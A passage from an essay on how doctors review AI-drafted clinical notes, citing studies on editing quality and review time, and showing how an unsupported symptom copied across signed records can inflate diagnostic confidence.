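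Doctors' review also distorts the evidence about why models add symptoms. Suppose a model's drafts contain ten familiar additions and ten odd ones, and doctors catch four of the familiar ones and nine of the odd ones. The signed notes then contain six familiar additions and one odd one. Someone who saw only those notes would conclude that the model nearly always errs by completing familiar patterns, although half of the errors in its drafts did not fit that explanation. Examples that critics collect from patients' records are likely to have this bias.

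Good writing can make the problem worse. Yesil (2026), in *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts*, reports on another trial, in which well-written but fabricated research abstracts persuaded acute-care doctors to act on them. Those doctors had no patient to remember and no chart to check, so the trial shows more about the effect of polished writing than about how doctors review notes.

Editing improves the documents overall. In a Kyoto study, *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026), 17 doctors wrote documents for six simulated eye patients, either from scratch or by editing a model's drafts. Specialists rated the edited discharge summaries 7.8 out of 10, the unedited drafts 6.0 and the summaries written from scratch 6.9. For referral letters, the scores were 8.0, 5.3 and 6.8, in the same order. The hospital's eye department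 had helped develop the software, only one specialist rated each case, and the ratings covered general quality as well as invented content.

The Kyoto doctors needed roughly six and a half minutes to edit a discharge summary, a minute less than they needed to write one. Hegselmann's annotators spent 12 to 18 minutes checking each summary for unsupported statements, though the summaries averaged little more than a hundred words. A doctor could work faster, since the annotators had to classify everything they found for their research. But a check anywhere near that thorough would take longer than writing the document by hand, and clinics buy these tools to save time.

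### After the signature

Once a doctor signs a note, it becomes part of the record that other people and programs rely on. Nadalini, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *Phase 1 Implementation of LLM-generated Discharge Summaries showing high Adoption*, studied how staff used AI drafts in a Dutch hospital, where 25 residents and physician assistants generated 379 draft summaries in nine weeks. They copied text from the drafts in 58.5 per cent of admissions, and the researchers could trace AI-written text in 29.1 per cent of the final discharge letters. The difference suggests that staff rewrote or deleted much of what they copied, but anything they kept went out under a clinician's name.

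Suppose "vomiting" survives in such a letter for the patient with nausea. The next doctor copies her history into a new note, and a specialist copies it from there. Her record now mentions vomiting three times, and a fourth doctor may read these as three independent reports. Suppose, using invented numbers, that this doctor puts the chance of a blocked bowel at 10 per cent (odds of 1 to 9) and that each genuine, independent report of vomiting would double the odds. Three such reports would raise them to 8 to 9, a chance of 47 per cent. But all three mentions came from one unsupported word, so the chance should have stayed at 10 per cent. Few doctors would calculate this, but repetition makes a claim look better established than it is.

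Deleting "vomiting" from the first letter doesn't remove the copies. The technical remedies also stop working, because a detector that compares a new summary with the chart will find vomiting there, and a link to the source will lead to a signed note. Only the original conversation could show that the patient never said it, and some scribes keep neither the recording nor the transcript. A model asked to summarise this chart should include the vomiting, because leaving it out would be unfaithful to the record.
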